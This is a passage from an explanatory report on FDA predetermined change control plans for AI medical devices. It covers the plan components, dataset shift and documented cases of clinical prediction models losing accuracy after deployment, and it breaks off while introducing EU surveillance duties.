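# Real-world performance monitoring as the backstop for pre-authorized AI updates

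## Pre-authorized updates and the failures their tests can miss

Medical devices increasingly contain software trained on patient data to read scans, monitor heart rhythms or estimate which patients are about to deteriorate. Manufacturers can often improve this software after sale by retraining it on newer records, and each retrained version is in effect a slightly different device. Regulators in the United States now let a manufacturer describe a set of such changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Regulators elsewhere are drafting similar rules. Once the regulator has authorized the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release any later version that meets the plan's terms without a new review.

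The tests in the plan take place before release, and performance monitoring takes place after it. Performance monitoring is the repeated measurement of a device's inputs, outputs or accuracy in real use. It is one part of postmarket surveillance, which covers all systematic collection and review of experience with a device on sale. Monitoring matters more under a PCCP because nobody can list in advance every way a later version might fail, or every way a hospital might change after a version passes its tests.

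### Why approve a change before it exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes devices by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For premarket approval (PMA), the route for the riskiest devices, the manufacturer must directly show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices with no predecessor to compare with. After authorization by any route, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission, which the law firm Knobbe Martens notes can delay improvements. This gives manufacturers a reason not to retrain a model even when retraining every few months would be useful. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms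 could not change over time. Locking is also risky because a model with a known fault stays in use while the repair waits for review.

FDA proposed PCCPs in a 2019 discussion paper, and in December 2022 Congress gave them a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA published detailed advice for AI devices in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, and reissued it under the same title in August 2025. The August version, which is current, seems to differ little from the December one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August version, lists the same three parts of a plan and places the flowchart and worked examples on the same pages. The December text cites the Quality System Regulation throughout, but a new quality management regulation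 has since replaced it, as *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, and FDA's Jessica Paulsen stressed in the agency's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that a PCCP is optional.

In an ordinary submission, FDA reviews test results for a finished version, but under a PCCP it reviews the design of the tests, and the manufacturer later produces the results and keeps them in its own files. If the manufacturer then submits some other change for review, it summarizes the updates made in the meantime, but FDA does not intend to re-review whether they were adequate. An update can therefore reach patients and be replaced by the next one without anyone outside the company checking its test results.

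Other regulators are taking a similar approach. The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA have jointly set out five principles, presented in the MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. According to MD+DI's *5 Guiding Principles for Predetermined Change Control Plans in MLMDs*, these build on an earlier principle that makers should monitor deployed models. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finished its own document, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which covers software generally. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a summary by the insurer Medmarc, highlights two of the document's conditions: no planned change may alter the device's intended use, and evidence from the market should help to show that the software still works properly.

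### The three parts of a plan

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a month and 5% of them have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. A model analyzes each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and raises an alert when its estimate of risk crosses a threshold. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 90%. Under an authorized PCCP, the manufacturer may retrain the model and release the new version if it scores at least 78% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity on a test set of patient records kept out of training. The plan's update bounds are these limits on what may change and on the minimum results before release. They resemble one of FDA's hypothetical examples, in which the maker of an imaging system may speed up its detection of lesions if sensitivity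 and specificity stay above a level fixed beforehand.

The first part of a PCCP, the **description of modifications**, lists the planned changes. FDA recommends that they be limited in number and specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on the same kind of input to improve accuracy, adding compatibility with new equipment, and improving performance in a particular group of patients within the population already covered. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every site gets the same version or each gets its own. For the sepsis alert, the manufacturer might plan to retrain every quarter on the same inputs, leave the threshold unchanged, and send one version to all hospitals.

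The second part, the **modification protocol**, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

Data management covers collecting new records and dividing them into training, tuning and test sets. It also covers the reference standard, which is the best available determination of what was true of each patient. For sepsis, that might be the judgment of a panel of clinicians who read the chart afterwards. FDA then wants to know how many clinicians are on the panel, what they see and how they settle disagreements. Re-training practices set out which parts of the model may change and what triggers re-training, such as a given quantity of new data or an observed drift.

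The performance evaluation part of the plan sets out the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each version only had to come within two percentage points of its predecessor, five updates could lower the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 70% while passing every test. Fixed floors like those in the invented plan prevent that decline, as far as the test set can measure it.

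The last component, update procedures, covers how the software reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them, and how the labeling changes. FDA also puts monitoring in this component.

The third part of the plan is the **impact assessment**, which weighs benefits against risks, including the risk of unintended bias. The manufacturer compares the unmodified device to the device with each change made alone. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, and explains how the protocol's tests control the risks. A table can link each change to the methods that support it.

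### Failed tests, departures from the plan, and monitoring

Under the protocol, a manufacturer commits in writing that if a change fails its evaluation and the failure is "unresolvable", it will record the failure and not make the change. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a regulatory specialist's comparison of the draft and final texts, points out that FDA added the "unresolvable" clarification in the final version. If a root-cause analysis traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may test again. That is sensible when, for example, a corrupted file spoiled the results. But the manufacturer also does the root-cause analysis, and it has an interest in the outcome.

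FDA considers a manufacturer to have deviated from an authorized predetermined change control plan (PCCP) if it does not or cannot follow the plan. The agency says a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", a legal status that can lead to seizure or an injunction. Choosing not to make a planned change is not a deviation. In one FDA example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The plan covered the retraining, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because it did not use the authorized method.

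The 2023 draft called for "real-world monitoring" plans. Under the final text, as Baumhardt notes, the manufacturer should describe its postmarket surveillance plans, which "may include" real-world monitoring. Baumhardt takes the new wording as a sign of a more formal approach, since surveillance is an established duty under quality-system standards. The wording can also be read as a weaker expectation, because complaints and adverse-event reports count as surveillance, and a manufacturer could collect both without ever measuring sensitivity in a working hospital.

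An appendix to the guidance lists good questions for a monitoring plan. FDA asks whether there is a risk-based plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why it is unnecessary. It also asks how the manufacturer will notice changes in subpopulations, how it will track misdiagnoses that fall short of an adverse event, and whether it has criteria for rollback (returning a device to an earlier version). FDA "anticipates" that manufacturers will monitor safety and effectiveness as they make changes, though whether any law requires them to measure accuracy is a separate question. Unlike the performance evaluation, which requires a new version to meet numbers fixed in advance, FDA's monitoring questions set no minimum performance below which a version already in use must be removed from use.

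The release test runs only when the manufacturer has a new version to release, so it never runs if the manufacturer never retrains. If a new version fails the test, the old one stays in place, but the failure doesn't show that the old one still works.

### What sensitivity and specificity leave out

A nurse who receives an alert does not know whether the patient has sepsis, and so cannot make direct use of a figure for "true cases" or "non-cases". The relevant figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who truly have the condition. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition. With *p* for prevalence:

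positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Calibration is how closely the risk estimates behind the alert match how often sepsis occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have sepsis. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for example if every estimate is twice the true risk.

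All these measures can change when the data change. Dataset shift is any difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it now receives. Here, *X* is a patient's recorded data and *Y* is whether that patient has sepsis. Three kinds of shift matter most.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(*X*), changes, while the chance of sepsis given the inputs, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. For example, a hospital may start admitting older patients, but patients with the same readings have the same risk as before. A well-calibrated model should stay calibrated if its training data included enough patients like the new ones. Its sensitivity and specificity can still change, because more patients may now have predicted risks close to the alert threshold.

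In prevalence shift, or label shift, sepsis becomes more or less common, so P(*Y*) changes, but the characteristics of septic and non-septic patients stay the same within each group. Sensitivity is calculated only from cases and specificity only from non-cases, so neither changes, but positive predictive value and calibration do.

In concept drift, P(*Y*|*X*) changes, so the same readings now correspond to a different risk. A new laboratory analyzer that reports higher values for the same blood would have this effect. Prevalence shift also changes P(*Y*|*X*), by Bayes' theorem, but it deserves separate treatment because the change is uniform and a simple rescaling of the risks can correct it.

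Hospitals rarely experience only one kind of change at a time. When sepsis becomes rarer, for example, the remaining cases often differ from those that no longer occur. Performance drift means any change over time in a deployed model's accuracy, whatever the cause.

### When sepsis becomes half as common

In an ordinary month, the hypothetical hospital has 500 patients with sepsis and 9,500 without. The device correctly flags 400 of the patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 950 of those without, so its positive predictive value, the share of its 1,350 alerts that are right, is about 30%. The next scenario halves prevalence to 2.5%, perhaps because a bad winter of respiratory infections has ended, and assumes a pure prevalence shift. The last column of the table adds a retrained version that only just meets its bounds.

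| | 5% prevalence, 80% / 90% | 2.5% prevalence, 80% / 90% | 2.5% prevalence, 78% / 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| True alerts | 400 | 200 | 195 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 50 | 55 |
| False alerts | 950 | 975 | 1,170 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 1,175 | 1,365 |
| Positive predictive value | 29.6% | 17.0% | 14.3% |

The percentages at the head of each column are sensitivity and specificity. An alert from the original device multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.80 / 0.10, or 8, at any prevalence. At 5% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 19 and become 8 to 19. At 2.5%, they start at 1 to 39 and become 8 to 39, a probability of 17%.

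The device stays within every bound in the plan. It still has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the test set, and it would score the same on this month's patients. Yet staff now answer nearly five false alerts for each true one, up from fewer than two and a half. A drop in accuracy within the bounds could not have caused this large an increase on its own. At the old prevalence, a version with the minimum 78% sensitivity and 88% specificity would have had a positive predictive value of about 25%, or about three false alerts for each true one.

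Requiring a minimum positive predictive value in the release test would not help much. The result would depend on the share of septic patients in the test set, which stays fixed however the hospital changes. Developers also often raise that share by adding extra septic cases to measure sensitivity precisely. Checking positive predictive value at the hospital requires data from current patients.

None of this means the model has got worse at its task. It misses 50 patients a month instead of 100 only because fewer patients have sepsis. A smaller share of its alerts are now correct, which a hospital might accept or might want to offset with a higher threshold. The model's risk estimates are also now too high. If it was well calibrated when 5% of patients had sepsis, patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk now have sepsis only about 11% of the time.

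### Other gaps in the release test

A **stale test set** may be a more common gap than prevalence, which is the easiest to quantify. If the manufacturer collected its test records three years ago, a passing score shows that the new version would have worked three years ago. The test can even reject the better version, because a model retrained on current patients may do worse on the old records than one that still fits the hospital as it was. FDA asks manufacturers to propose their own way of keeping their data relevant as equipment, practice and patients change.

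Reusing a test set also gives inadequate candidates more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the set contains 500 septic patients and a candidate's true sensitivity is 76%, below the 78% floor. It will still score 78% or more about 15% of the time. If the manufacturer tries ten such candidates, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is around 80%. Candidates that share a test set tend to make similar errors, so the real figure is lower, but it still grows with each attempt. The manufacturer could require the lower confidence limit, rather than the score, to clear 78%, but with only 500 cases, most versions as good as the original would then fail. FDA asks about both sample size and reuse, and an outsider judging a plan needs to consider the two answers together.

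The bounds also apply to averages, so they can miss a decline in a subgroup. Overall sensitivity can stay the same when detection improves in a large group of patients but worsens in a small one. FDA asks manufacturers to name the high-risk subgroups they will evaluate, but manufacturers can name only those they have thought of.

**Clinical practice** changes too. Suppose that doctors at the invented hospital order a lactate test, a blood test that can reveal failing circulation, mainly when they already suspect sepsis. The model learns to treat the order itself as a warning sign. The hospital then makes the test routine for every emergency admission, and the model begins to flag patients nobody was worried about. This is concept drift, and a test set collected before the new policy does not reflect it. A change in the definition of sepsis would be even harder to handle. The manufacturer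 could keep testing against a definition that clinicians have abandoned, or it could adopt the new one. Adopting it would be a departure from the manufacturer's plan, as with the ventilator software, and would probably require a new submission.

Finally, **staff** may change how they use the device while the model and the patients stay the same. FDA rightly asks whether testing on a database is enough or whether users need to interact with the device, but a usability study before release cannot show what people will do after a year of false alarms. If nurses come to act on only half of the alerts, true and false alike, the device helps 200 of the 500 septic patients each month instead of 400, while its measured sensitivity stays at 80%. Too much trust also does harm, because nurses reassured by the absence of an alert may look less closely at the 100 septic patients the device misses each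 month.

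## Documented cases of clinical AI losing accuracy after deployment

The hospital with the sepsis alert is invented, but researchers have documented similar problems at real hospitals. Their results need careful reading, because a model that scores poorly at a working hospital has not necessarily got worse.

When a model is less accurate at a hospital than its developers reported, its accuracy there may have declined since deployment. It may instead never have been as accurate there as at the sites where its developers tested it. Or the developers and the hospital may have measured different things, for instance by defining sepsis differently. Showing a decline requires at least two measurements at the same site, made the same way at different times, and some of the best-known studies have only one. A hospital can catch a decline by comparing each month's accuracy with the last, but a model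 that was poor from the first day will look steady. To catch this, the hospital needs to test the model on local patients, ideally before anyone acts on its alerts.

Most of the studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients (discrimination), so it can hold steady while calibration worsens or the alert threshold stops suiting the hospital.

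### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many US hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The model raised alerts in 18% of them and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. About one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with timely antibiotics. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

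The study covers a single period of less than a year, so it cannot show whether that gap reflects a decline. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh attributed the gap to how each side defined sepsis and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so cases that staff already suspected could count as successful predictions. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

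In a later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored a newer Epic model against three standard definitions of sepsis, using the same patients and predictions each time. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

Poor transfer probably also played a part. Outside validations of the original model have produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the accuracy of several Epic prediction tools varied widely in outside studies and was lower than Epic's own figures.

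It is harder to say whether the original model also declined over time. The closest evidence comes from *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news outlet STAT. It describes models trained on public hospital data to imitate commercial sepsis tools. One of them, a neural network using Epic's inputs, fell from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. This makes a decline in Epic's own product plausible but doesn't document one, because that product was a logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, and the imitation never ran in a hospital.

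### The surge in alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Spring 2020 is a clear example of hospital conditions changing while the Epic sepsis model was in use. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one alert per patient per day. For eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert on a given day stayed at 9% or 10%. It was 21% three weeks after the first case and 23% two weeks later.

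Part of that rise occurred because there were fewer inpatients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. If none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the same 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day, so staff had more alerts to answer during a pandemic.

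University of Michigan nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. That was fast compared with the other cases, but anyone tracking a daily count would have noticed the problem slightly sooner, because the share of patients with alerts across the 24 hospitals had already reached 15% in the third week.

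It is less clear whether the model's accuracy had fallen. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the patients with alerts were gravely ill. More than a quarter of hospitalized COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. The alerts may have reasonably reflected how sick those patients were but still been of little use, because hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection. This distinction matters a great deal when deciding whether to retrain the model or change what staff do with an alert.

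### What evaluations of the revised model have found

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with a set of decision trees and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original and updated versions of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Only the new version, which all four systems had tuned locally, triggered alerts. It did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared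 with 7% to 14% for the original.

The four sites used the same definition of sepsis, so the differences in the model's performance are good evidence that it works better at some sites than others. The score threshold that detected 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have detected well under 60% of cases there. The model did worst at the two sites made up only of large specialist centers, where more patients develop sepsis after days in the hospital. Wong and colleagues suspect that these cases are harder to predict.

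False alarms remain a burden because, if every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Counting each score separately also lowers the AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.83 over a whole hospital stay. A monitoring team that switched from counting patients to counting scores would therefore see the AUROC drop by around 0.1 even if the model's performance had not changed.

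Data collection at each site began when the site switched versions and lasted from two months at Emory to more than 17 months at Oregon Health & Science University. But Wong and colleagues calculated accuracy over each site's whole period, so their figures cannot show whether it declined over that time. Staff responses to the alerts can also inflate measured accuracy, because an alert may prompt the tests and antibiotics that define a case.

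Dutta and colleagues avoided that last difficulty by running the revised model silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area and beyond. They had trained it on local patients from the first five months of 2023. They measured its accuracy every week from March to August 2024, over 198,494 encounters, and detected no drift. The model's accuracy was stable even though its training data was already more than nine months old when the study began, but the study was short. With about 240 sepsis cases a week, a small drop in accuracy would be hard to tell from chance, and the 24 weeks did not include a full winter.

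### Risk estimates that grew too high over nine years

The best evidence of decline in the strict sense is older and comes from US veterans' hospitals. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage during a hospital stay. They trained the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them, unchanged, on each of the following nine years. Because the hospitals, the outcome and the models stayed the same, differences in performance between years reflect changes over time.

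All seven models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, with an AUROC of around 0.75 throughout, but their calibration worsened as they increasingly predicted more kidney injury than occurred. Van Calster and colleagues, discussing the study in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. A model that kept predicting an average of 7.7% would have overstated the risk by about a quarter at the end. If the models treated age and diabetes as risk factors, as they presumably did, their average prediction would have risen, making the error larger.

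Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction mainly to the falling rate of injury, a slower version of the prevalence shift in the sepsis example. They also found changes in how the inputs related to the outcome, a form of concept drift, which affected some types of model more than others. The overprediction kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the neural network.

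Anyone monitoring these models by AUROC alone would have seen nothing wrong for nine years. Davis and colleagues also argued against relying on fixed updates once or twice a year, because accuracy sometimes fell quickly between long stable periods. Their models were for research, so they harmed no patients, but nobody learned of the drift through monitoring, and the paper was published five years after the data ended.

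EuroSCORE, a scoring system that surgeons did use, shows the same pattern more starkly. It estimates the risk of dying in the hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average mortality EuroSCORE predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, a hospital with a mortality of 5%, nearly twice the average, could still have appeared to be doing better than expected when compared with the score.

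### Models that failed when the records system changed

A software change can disrupt a model suddenly, leaving a monitoring team less time to respond than slow drift does. In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that recorded intensive care data, and the new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that read the old codes directly would have treated heart rate as missing and item 220045 as an unfamiliar measurement.

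Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, reconstructed how that would have affected prediction models. They trained models on earlier years of records from a set of 21,877 intensive care stays and tested them on later years. When the models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care, the AUROC of the worst-affected model, a random forest, fell by 0.29. For predicting long stays, the drop was 0.10.

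One version of the experiment retrained the models every year on all the data collected so far. Most still did not recover quickly, presumably because the old codes dominated the training data for years. One type of neural network began to recover after about two years of data from the new system. Retraining may therefore not correct drift as quickly as a monitoring plan assumes. The invented sepsis plan, for instance, lets the manufacturer retrain every quarter on the same inputs, but those inputs would no longer exist after a change like this one.

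Redefining the model's inputs worked much better. Clinicians sorted the 181 raw measurements into 68 medical concepts, so that both codes for heart rate counted as heart rate. With those groupings, the drop shrank to 0.06 for deaths and 0.03 for long stays. But a PCCP that authorizes only retraining would probably not cover this change.

These were also research models, and someone would probably notice within days if a live system suddenly lost all its inputs. A change that recodes only a few inputs would be easier to miss. No one published the effect of the 2008 change for 11 years, partly because the public version of the database protects privacy by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount into the 22nd century. Researchers who used it could not train models on earlier years and test them on later ones. They mixed all the years together, and their results looked better than a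 hospital could have expected in practice.

### A breast-screening model and a mammography upgrade

Poor transfer and a later change can also affect the same product at the same site, as happened in tests of Mia, breast-screening software from the British company Kheiron. Researchers ran Mia on 55,916 mammograms taken between 2016 and 2019 by the screening service in Scotland's Grampian region. The service had recalled 5.0% of the women screened for further tests. With its preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7%.

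The failure occurred when Mia was used on a model of mammography machine on which nobody had previously evaluated it. The software ranked the images very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its scores on this equipment were too high for the threshold. Kheiron calculated a new threshold from a sample of 16,204 local screens.

The researchers found a second problem when they plotted Mia's recall rates by month using the new threshold. The rate jumped on four of the five machines, on different dates. Information stored with the images showed that each jump followed an upgrade of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Mia itself had not changed, and the upgrade had no comparable effect on the human readers.

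Setting separate thresholds for the two software versions brought the overall recall rate down to 13.0%. Mia would then have caught 277 of the 303 cancers in the test data, while the first human reader caught 261, but it would still have recalled more than twice as many women as that reader did.

The tests were retrospective, so Mia's scores did not lead to any recalls, and the results appeared in 2023, about four years after the last mammograms. In live use, a simple count of recalls on each machine could have revealed the jump within a month or so, without waiting for cancer diagnoses. A release test under a PCCP would not have detected the jump, because the AI manufacturer had not released an update. The manufacturer might not have known about the upgrade unless the screening service had told it.

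### Newer studies of deployed systems

Most of this evidence concerns research models or reconstructions. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems that a large healthcare organization was using on real patients, and compared their accuracy before and after deployment. All four got worse. In one, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 and the calibration slope from 1.01 to 0.71. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread about as widely as true risks. At 0.71 they are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low risks understated. As in the veterans' hospitals, calibration tended to worsen first.

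Kopanitsa found that the declines were associated more with changes in how and when staff recorded data than with changes in the patients. Missing or late inputs were often the earliest warning sign. But the systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the results against what the developers reported. The study also excluded any system that had been retrained or given a new threshold, so it cannot show whether regular updates would have helped.

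Changes in laboratory testing can also harm a model's performance more than an overall figure shows. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, published in 2025, examined shifts in two blood tests, one for heart strain and one for clots. Among patients with respiratory disease, the AUROC fell by 0.12.

Other models have remained useful over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium over four years and found no significant change in AUROC. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones, showed that the models remained just as useful. These findings qualify the kidney-injury results, because measurable drift may be too small to change anyone's treatment.

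A model can also lose accuracy at the moment of deployment and then stay level. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes software that predicts when inpatients will go home. In live use, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 9% lower than in testing. It then stayed at around 44% from January 2023 to April 2024. The developers suspected that the live database the model used after deployment did not quite match the offline copy of the hospital's data they had trained it on. Comparing only the test score with the April 2024 score would make this initial drop look like drift.

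Fewer studies directly compare successive versions of a product. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* summarizes a 2025 study by Taib and colleagues, who tested two successive versions of Lunit's breast-screening software on 600 cases from a British scheme for assessing human readers. The AUROC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new, not a statistically significant difference. This is reassuring about that one update, and an outside group did the testing. But the cases came from a fixed collection with extra cancers added, so the study would miss the same problems as a manufacturer's release test.

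### FDA status, and updates released under a PCCP

Little of the evidence of declining accuracy comes from products with a documented FDA authorization. The 2026 evaluation by Wong and colleagues gives no FDA status for either version of the Epic model. Mia had a CE mark, which indicates compliance with European rules, not FDA authorization. The kidney-injury and intensive care models were never products, and Kopanitsa's systems are not named.

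None of the documented failures involved an update released under a PCCP. In most of them, the model stayed the same while the hospital, patients or equipment changed. The absence of PCCP cases is weak evidence that pre-authorized updates are safe, because a bad update might leave no public record if the manufacturer quickly replaced it.

Routine monitoring uncovered none of the failures in the table below. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and these cases fit that description. However, the published record may exaggerate the problem, since a hospital that finds and fixes a fault early has little reason to write a paper about it.

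| Case | What changed | Study design | Size of effect | How it came to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model, Michigan | Definition of sepsis, and probably the site | One health system, 38,455 past hospitalizations | AUROC 0.63, against Epic's 0.76–0.83 | Hospital researchers | About 3 years from the model's release |
| Epic model, COVID-19 | Patient mix | Alert counts at 24 hospitals | Patients with alerts: 9% to 21% a day; accuracy not measured | Nurses' complaints at Michigan | 3–4 weeks |
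| Kidney-injury models | Injury became rarer, patients older | 7 research models tested over 9 later years | Growing overprediction; AUROC steady | Research | 5 years after the last data |
| Intensive care models | Records system | 21,877 past stays | AUROC down by up to 0.29 | Research | 11 years |
| Mia, Scotland | Mammography machine software | 55,916 past screens | Monthly recall rate: 8–13% to 24–39% | Research | About 4 years after the last data |
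| Kopanitsa's four systems | Mainly data recording and timing | Before-and-after comparison in live use | In one system, AUROC 0.82 to 0.78 and calibration slope 1.01 to 0.71 | Research | Published in 2026 |
| Revised Epic model, Mass General Brigham | Nothing detected | Silent run, 198,494 encounters | No drift in 24 weeks | Weekly measurement | Not applicable |

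## Who has to monitor, and how much monitoring takes place

In the United States and Europe, the law makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring a medical device. But hospitals hold most of the records that show whether the device was right, such as later diagnoses and deaths, and regulators mainly receive reports of individual incidents. A device can therefore lose accuracy for years without anyone measuring the loss, even if all three do what the law requires.

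### Duties under US law

US manufacturers must run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, making and correcting their products. Since February 2026, FDA's rules for these systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, listed the relevant clauses in comments quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. They require manufacturers to gather feedback, handle complaints, control products that fail to meet requirements, and make improvements based partly on postmarket surveillance. The clauses apply equally to a sepsis alert and a surgical clamp, and they set no schedule for measuring sensitivity.

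Manufacturers must also report certain incidents to FDA, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They generally have 30 days, or five if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

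Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA can also order postmarket surveillance of some moderate- and high-risk devices, including those that pose a serious risk if they fail. The manufacturer must then submit a surveillance plan and carry out studies, according to *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025). A sepsis alert might well qualify, since an untreated case can be fatal, but the duty begins only if FDA issues an order. The agency also has fewer people to identify such devices, since its staff shrank by about 2,500, or nearly 15%, between 2023 and September 2025.

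FDA sometimes makes monitoring a condition of authorization. Sandalow and colleagues note that such conditions are more common for De Novo and PMA devices than for those cleared through a 510(k). But more than 96% of AI devices come through a 510(k), according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

A PCCP can partly fill this gap. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented sepsis alert promises in its plan to measure sensitivity at five hospitals every quarter, and FDA authorizes the plan. Skipping the measurements would presumably deviate from the plan. If the manufacturer promises only to review complaints, the general rules don't require it to measure sensitivity as well. A hospital considering a device with a PCCP should ask exactly what monitoring the manufacturer has committed to in the plan.

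The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support tools from the definition of a medical device, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. These tools don't need a PCCP, and their makers don't have to send FDA incident reports. A hospital that wants such a tool monitored must do it itself or require it in the purchase contract.

### Duties under the EU's device law

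The European Union's Medical Device Regulation more explicitly requires manufacturers to actively look for problems. It defines postmarket surveillance as a systematic procedure to "proactively collect and review experience" with a device. Articles 83 to 86 contain the core duties.

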